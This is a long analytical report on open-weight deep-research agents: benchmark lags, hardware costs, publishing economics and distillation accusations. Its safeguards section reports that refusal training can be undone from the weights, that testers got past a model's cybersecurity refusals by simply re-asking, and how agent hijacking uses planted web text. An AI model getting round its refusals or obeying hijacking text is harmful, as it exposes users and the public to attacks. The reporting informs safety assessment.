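Running many agents at once was the earliest route, and it can make a paper's claims confusing. *WebResearcher* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that another Alibaba system scored 51.7% in September, 21.7 points ahead of the best open alternative. But that score came from several parallel agents whose reports were combined by a larger model, while the alternative scored 30.0% without this method. A single WebResearcher agent scored 37.3%, so its lead on equal terms was about 7 points.

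Extra runs help because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that the open model GLM-4.5 needed about 75 tool calls to find a candidate answer on BrowseComp but only 18 to check one. Taking the most common answer from eight runs gave 35.7% accuracy. Another 24 runs raised this to 40.8% and used about 560 more tool calls. Having the model check the answers from the first eight runs instead raised accuracy to 45% with about 100 more calls.

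With further tuning, the team reached 54% with GLM-4.5 and 69% with Alibaba's agent. It ran its main experiments on a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions. If the 54% comes from that sample, chance could explain GLM-4.5's small lead over OpenAI's tool, but not the larger lead of Alibaba's agent.

*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* reports that OpenAI's results ranged from about 10% with little computing to 51.5% with a great deal. Comparing many open runs with one run of the closed tool is therefore fairer than it may seem, since both used a lot of computing. Nobody outside OpenAI can match the two computing budgets exactly, so the range of 226 to 302 days is more reliable than any one of the three figures.

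This lag is longer than most estimates for general models, even Epoch's strict six months. Research training may have taken time to copy, or o3 may have been an unusually strong model to match. On Epoch's index, o3 scores 147.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146.5, so the best-known open models were only just reaching o3's general level when one of them caught up on BrowseComp. That fits the second explanation, though both could be true.

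The next lag could be shorter, because developers now train general models for research from the start. DeepSeek used more than 50,000 search tasks in V3.2's reinforcement learning. To create these tasks, its agents explored obscure people, places and things on the web, wrote questions about them, and kept only the questions for which the reference answer was correct and every other proposed answer was wrong.

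By February 2026, *GLM-5* reported 75.9% on BrowseComp with context management. However, BrowseComp is a fixed benchmark that tests fact-finding. In a blind comparison by Xie and colleagues, people preferred reports from OpenAI's current tool to QUEST's, so open systems had not caught up with the product people were buying.

### Who can run an open agent

Anyone may download open weights, but the largest models need expensive servers. A rough rule for the memory required is

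memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

Developers often compress weights from 16 bits to about 4 to save memory, at some cost in quality.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu 2 | 4 billion | 2 GB | 44.6% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 30.5 billion | 15 GB | 43.4% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 196 billion | 98 GB | 69.0% with context management |
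| Amazon Ergo | about 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | – |

Alibaba's agent uses only some of its parameters for each token, which makes it faster but doesn't save memory, because a computer still has to load all of them. A long search needs extra memory for its context. *Step 3.5 Flash* keeps its model under 200 billion parameters so that it fits on a high-end workstation with 128 GB of memory. A 4-billion-parameter model fits on an ordinary laptop, and the smallest version of QUEST has only 2 billion.

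For people with ordinary computers, the lag is much longer. DR Tulu 2 came out 667 days after OpenAI's launch and still scored 7 points below the original tool on BrowseComp. Glasseeker-9B, about twice the size of DR Tulu 2, had reached 61.6% on BrowseComp by October 2026, roughly 20 months after the launch, but it did much worse on fresh questions, so that score may overstate its ability. For general models, Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. Mozilla found that the best model that runs on a single graphics processor was 23 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index, while the best model that runs on one server was 10 points below.

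A local agent can keep a confidential question from the company that made the model. This could matter to a lawyer researching a client's case or a doctor looking into a patient's symptoms. But the agent still sends queries to a search engine and requests pages from websites, and a series of narrow queries can reveal a lot about the original question. Full privacy would require searching a collection stored on the user's own computers, which works for a firm's files or a medical library but not for recent news.

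Open weights also make an agent easier to audit. As AISI points out, a provider can't change or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. An auditor can therefore run the exact version that produced a disputed report and read every query it made, whereas that version of a closed tool may no longer be available. The auditor also needs saved copies of the web pages, because the live web will have changed.

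### Safeguards that stay behind

The same permanence makes misuse harder to stop. A company that runs a closed tool can monitor requests, block dangerous ones with a separate filter, ban users and fix weaknesses as it finds them. Nobody can impose these measures on people who run a model privately. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights themselves, but AISI warns that someone who has the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals of some cybersecurity tasks without undoing the training, by asking again a few times.

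CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American comparison models. It also found that GLM-5.2 was potentially more resistant to agent hijacking than other Chinese open models. In a hijacking attack, an attacker uses text on a web page to try to give the agent new instructions. Resistance to hijacking protects users, so those who download the model have no reason to remove it and are more likely to keep it than refusals that get in their way.

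The clearest evidence of danger comes from cybersecurity. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. An open research agent might help someone collect scattered information about a weapon or a private person, but AISI warns against extending its cybersecurity results to other abilities. The tests of QUEST and DR Tulu 2 measured research ability, not how much the systems would help someone with harmful aims. A small research agent also probably adds limited risk while larger open models can do the same searches better.

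AISI treats the months of lag as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models, before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. The lag for small agents gives defenders no extra time against an attacker who can rent a large server. The open models are also cheap to use. At listed prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

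### Whether access to chips sets the lag

If open developers lag mainly because they have less computing power, cutting their supply should increase the lag. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 may provide a test. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which avoided the need to import them. The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

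The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026).

Slower releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were as good as before. Suppose a model is L₀ days behind on release and the next one comes P days later. The lag rises steadily from L₀ to L₀ + P, so its average is

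L₀ + P/2.

With Kimi K3.1 Pro's release lag of 64 days, the average lag is about five months if a new model comes out every six months, and about eight months if one comes out every year. Less computing power could also make each model weaker and raise L₀. But another open developer could release a better model between those releases, which would shorten the lag for open models as a whole.

It is too early to see any effect, because Kimi K3.1 Pro came out two weeks before the rule came into force. Even a clear slowdown would be hard to interpret. The same news report describes a crackdown on distillation, so Chinese developers could lose access to chips and to closed models' outputs at about the same time.

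The evidence suggests that computing power matters but isn't the only cause of the lag. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Yet Amazon, which runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, released an open model that was further behind than the one from China's Moonshot. If computing power alone set the lag, Amazon's model should have been less far behind than Moonshot's, unless Amazon chose to spend less on it.

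Training an existing model to do deep research takes few chips. QUEST's training used 32 Nvidia H100s, while StepFun trained its general model, Step 3.5 Flash, on a cluster of 4,096 H800s. But QUEST and DR Tulu 2 started from Alibaba's Qwen models, so the rule could also slow American research agents if it delays the next Qwen.

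## Why firms publish or withhold agent know-how

The teams behind QUEST and DR Tulu 2 could start from Qwen because Alibaba gives it away. Training such a model is expensive, so Alibaba presumably expects something in return. The usual explanation is that the publisher earns money from a complement, a second product that people buy along with the first. Let m be the profit on each unit of the complement, ΔQ the extra units the publisher sells because the model is free, and L the profit it gives up by not selling the model itself. Publishing pays when

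m · ΔQ > L.

Companies rarely describe their motives this way, so the account below is partly inferred from what they sell, though it fits most of the releases fairly well.

### What publishers sell instead

Cloud and chip companies sell the computing that a free model needs. Alibaba rents out servers, as does Amazon, which released Ergo. Nvidia makes both the Nemotron model behind OpenResearcher and the chips that such models usually run on. A popular release also brings attention. Alibaba's research agent topped Hugging Face's list of most downloaded models, according to McConnon's IBM article *Deep research on a dime*. Alibaba used the occasion to promote a legal research agent, Tongyi FaRui.

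The extra computing sales may go to a company other than the model's developer, though. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States and has paid Alibaba nothing for them. Another company sold the computing.

Model hosts benefit from good open models, whoever makes them. Fireworks, for example, charges customers by the token to run open models, so a new one gives it something more to sell without giving up any income from models of its own. Hugging Face had a similar reason to publish its rebuild, which showed off its smolagents library. LangChain, which makes tools for developers, gives its research scaffold away and sells a service for tracing and testing what agents do. A scaffold that makes hundreds of model calls per report creates some demand for that service.

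L is small for a lab that is catching up, because few customers will pay full price for an unfamiliar model that trails the leaders. Open weights also reach customers who would never send their data to a Chinese company but will run a Chinese model on American servers.

The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China see a state strategy in this. In a joint report of November 2026, they point out that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and they quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The chairmen also say that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing.

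Ordinary business reasons could explain much of the same behaviour, and both accounts could be true. The chairmen's evidence shows that licence terms are tightening as the models improve, with new licences requiring some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They read this as China starting to profit from dependence on its models. The inequality also predicts this tightening for any company, since L grows once a laboratory has a model that people would pay for.

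Universities and non-profits have no product to protect, and they benefit when other researchers use and cite their work. This probably explains why QUEST and DR Tulu came with training data and code, while Alibaba withheld the questions and trajectories for its agent, the material that would help a rival most.

### What closed laboratories give away

Closed laboratories also publish agent know-how. For a company that sells access to a model, the scaffold is a complementary product, so a better free scaffold leads to more use of the model.

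The most detailed example of published know-how is Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system*, from June 2025. In this system, a lead agent directs sub-agents that search in parallel. Each sub-agent has its own context window, so together they can read far more than one agent could. The lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens, which could include the plan.

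Anthropic was also open about what went wrong. The developer Simon Willison notes that early versions started 50 sub-agents for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist and distracted each other with updates. The engineers dealt with this mostly by rewriting the prompts, and they added example prompts to Anthropic's public sample code. This helps rebuilders, who would otherwise have to find the same faults themselves and pay for the failed runs.

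On an internal research test, Anthropic compared one Claude Opus 4 agent working alone with a multi-agent system in which Opus 4 directed several Sonnet 4 agents, and the multi-agent system did 90.2% better. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system split up the list and succeeded, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

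A single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and Anthropic's multi-agent runs used about 15 times as many, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs*. The multi-agent system in this comparison therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. Anthropic didn't publish the internal test, so outsiders can't check how much of the gain would remain if both used the same number of tokens.

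The account explains how to organise the agents but leaves out how Anthropic trained Claude to search and what tasks it trained on. Outsiders who copy the design still have to supply a model. The obvious choice is Claude, so Anthropic can benefit from the copying.

OpenAI and Google similarly released free libraries for building agents in 2025, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's Agent Development Kit. These handle the routine parts of an agent, such as calling tools and passing work from one agent to another. Google also published the code of a small research agent that searches the web with Gemini, identifies gaps in the results and searches again. Developers can learn a lot about scaffolds from this code, but it stays on the lowest rung of openness because it doesn't include the trained research models, training tasks or browsing systems behind the companies' own products.

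### Hidden reasoning and terms of use

Closed companies protect the know-how they don't publish partly by hiding their models' reasoning. OpenAI's tool shows a second model's paraphrase of the reasoning. Anthropic's service returns a reference to Claude's raw reasoning instead of the text, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Hiding the reasoning makes these models harder to imitate, because a model trained to copy another learns most easily from a full record of each thought and action.

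Hiding a closed model's reasoning is only a partial defence. Open teams can take trajectories from open models, as OpenResearcher did, or train without a teacher, as Ai2 did with DR Tulu 2. A closed model's ordinary answers are also useful in training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics and used the grades as the reward for reinforcement learning. Hiding Claude's reasoning wouldn't stop that, because the grade is part of the answer Claude returns.

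In their contracts, OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. These terms could affect an academic project like QUEST, which relied on Claude and GPT models for much of its data, but the public accusations of violations so far concern companies.

### The campaign against distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said the laboratories had concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

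The accusations grew over the year. In June Anthropic accused people affiliated with Alibaba, and in September it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to them and another 23 million to Moonshot. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI also accused Moonshot on 30 September.

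A single research run, or trajectory, takes many exchanges with a model. If each run takes 100, Moonshot's alleged 23 million exchanges would make about 230,000 trajectories, and Alibaba's alleged 151 million would make about 1.5 million. QUEST's fine-tuning used 23,920 trajectories. The alleged volumes would therefore be ample for teaching a model to search, but they don't show how much the finished models gained.

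Moonshot employees and outside experts disputed the accusations. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes him along with outside experts, who called the accusations "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (Li Yutong, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, credited K3's performance to a new architecture and denied that the model was a distilled copy.

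Xian's reply works against the idea that Moonshot built all of K3 from Fable's outputs, but less well against the smaller claim that Moonshot fine-tuned K3 on some of them. Fable 5 first came out around 9 June, going by the dates in Raschka's analysis, and fine-tuning can be quick (QUEST's took about a day, though for a far smaller model). The exchanges with Moonshot that Anthropic described in September also mostly involved Anthropic's Opus models.

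Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, conceded that distillation couldn't account for K3's performance. Moonshot may therefore have both distilled Claude and made advances of its own.

When the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Alibaba had not responded. The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". In September, after several US agencies issued a joint advisory, China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures. A ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*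 (Chen and Li, 2026).

Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method and that laboratories routinely use it on their own models. The dispute is about permission, and it mixes up several legal questions. Breaking a company's terms is a contract issue, copyright in outputs is a separate one, and opening accounts with stolen cards is fraud whatever the accounts are for.

Outsiders cannot easily judge the evidence, because Anthropic identified the laboratories from account data, payment patterns and network addresses that only it and its partners can see. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February post to argue for export controls on chips. Its accusations are detailed, however, and OpenAI separately made a similar one against Moonshot.

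Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. QUEST's larger model and DR Tulu 2 both start from Qwen3.5, so if Anthropic is right, even an agent trained "without any distillation" inherited something from Claude. But QUEST came out in May 2026, so Alibaba must have finished Qwen3.5 before the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic counted, and any help from Claude would have come from earlier exchanges.

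### Signs that open models are taking business

Dean Ball also complained that open weights reduce the commercial return on frontier models. The price gap gives companies like OpenAI some reason to worry. In September 2026, Mozilla reported that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's index and cost 60% as much. It scored two points below Claude Fable 5 and cost 30% as much.

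By Mozilla's figures, the price of the cheapest model at the level of GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, halving every seven or eight months. Better chips and software would have caused part of that fall even without open releases.

Fireworks, which hosts open models, processed over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, according to Cloutier and colleagues, about twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March. But the two figures are months apart, and the comparison leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly. Tokens also differ in price, and twice as many tokens at 30% of the price bring in only 60% of the revenue.

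On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August had open weights, and seven of those were Chinese. DeepSeek overtook Google, which had led in weekly requests for 51 weeks. Developers who choose such a service want to switch models easily, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most customers.

The House report also gives examples from individual companies. One of Airbnb's Qwen models powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told investigators that its engineers had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers. It had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, also uses Chinese models.

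These companies have adopted the models, but we can't tell from their cases how much closed companies lost. If each of Airbnb's 80,000 daily exchanges took 5,000 tokens and a closed model cost $5 per million tokens, the bill would be $2,000 a day, or about $730,000 a year. Losing thousands of such customers would matter to a closed laboratory, but losing a few dozen wouldn't. The committees chose the three companies as examples, so we can't use them to judge which number is more realistic. IANS also notes that Airbnb and DoorDash pay Chinese developers nothing, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use these models.

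### Signs that closed firms are holding on

Anthropic's sales have grown quickly even though open models have been only months behind. By August 2026, its revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

That figure rules out a collapse, but revenue might have grown faster, or prices might have stayed higher, if there had been no open models.

Early releases got more attention than use. Cloutier and colleagues say nobody used DeepSeek R1 for economically valuable work, although it caused a sensation in January 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are different because these models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. Hugging Face released its rebuild of deep research within days of OpenAI's tool, and the rebuild's developer said it wasn't a production app. Alibaba's agent topped the download list, but people download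 many models they never use.

Mozilla's survey of developers suggests why. Open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common difficulty was the cost of infrastructure, named by 27% of respondents, while 17% said the models weren't good enough. A closed research tool comes with servers, search access and support, but users of a rebuild have to arrange most of that themselves. Half of the developers used both kinds of model, so open models are often used alongside closed ones instead of replacing them.

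All these figures are for general models. They show that open models have become serious competitors for some kinds of work, especially handling large volumes of simple requests, but not that customers are leaving closed deep-research tools for open rebuilds.

### OpenAI's rising query limits

OpenAI expanded access to deep research in the months after launch, but the timing alone does not show that free rebuilds forced it to do so. Hugging Face published its rebuild on 4 February 2025, and OpenAI opened its tool to all Plus subscribers on 25 February. By 24 April, the monthly limit for Pro subscribers had risen to 250 queries, from 100 at launch. Plus, Team, Enterprise and Edu users got 25, and free users got five.

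But OpenAI had announced both steps on 2 February, two days before the rebuild appeared. It expected to reach Plus users in about a month, and it promised all paying users much higher limits once it had a cheaper version built on a smaller model. In April it raised the limits by adding a version based on o4-mini. Users switched to this lighter version automatically once they had used up their allowance of the full one, so much of the increase came from queries that cost OpenAI less.

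Rebuilds may still have affected the timing and the limits. ChatGPT Plus subscribers got access after 23 days, a week earlier than "about a month" suggests, and OpenAI might have set the April limits lower without competition. But Google had been selling a rival product since December 2024, so closed competitors could have had the same effect. To show that rebuilds mattered, we would need evidence that separates their effect from that of falling costs and closed rivals, such as internal OpenAI documents or a price cut made before costs fell.

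### Whether the market stays concentrated

Another worry is that open agents don't spread power very far, because they depend on a few suppliers. Tongyi DeepResearch, OpenSeeker, QUEST and both versions of DR Tulu are all built on Alibaba's Qwen models. If Alibaba stopped publishing these models, each team would have to switch to another base model. The House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

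Models already downloaded would keep working, so the risk lies in the next generation. The largest open models are also too big for most users to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take about 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, so most people who want it will rent it from Moonshot or another hosting company. Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions soon after K3's launch because demand had nearly reached its servers' capacity.

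Several hosts can offer exactly the same open model, so they compete in a way that closed laboratories don't. This also limits what a developer can charge. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its list price for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first such rise by an open developer in Mozilla's records. Customers who objected could use the same weights through a cheaper host. That protection weakens if new licences restrict who may run the models commercially. The services that connect customers to hosts may also become fewer or be sold. The payments company Stripe agreed to buy one of them, OpenRouter, that same month.

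Companies can also become dependent through their own software. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. The House chairmen compare this with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison seems strained for a model running on American servers. The committees agree that running it there greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China, and a company can test a replacement beside the old model before switching. But a model is harder to trace than a piece of equipment, because developers can modify it, rename it and build it into other products.

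Search may be the main constraint on open teams. Most train and run their agents on commercial search services, whose cost, limits and behaviour they cannot control, as Chen, Faria and colleagues note. The fees are modest. OpenResearcher's estimates work out at $1 per thousand searches with Serper and $5 with SerpAPI, so a run with 100 searches costs 10 to 50 cents. Losing access is the greater danger, because both services resell results from search engines, mainly Google, which sells its own deep-research tool.

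Ai2's simulated environments remove most of this dependence during training, although the team still had to collect the pages from the web once. An agent that answers questions about current events needs live search every time someone uses it. A public web index would help with that, unlike open weights or open training data, but a university group can't easily afford to keep one up to date.

The worry about closed helper models, such as those QUEST used, looks less likely to last. DR Tulu 2 learned to search without copying a teacher model, and small open models did well at some of QUEST's checking. A team that builds on Qwen, rents a server and pays for search has more suppliers than one that buys everything from OpenAI, and it can replace most of them without starting again.
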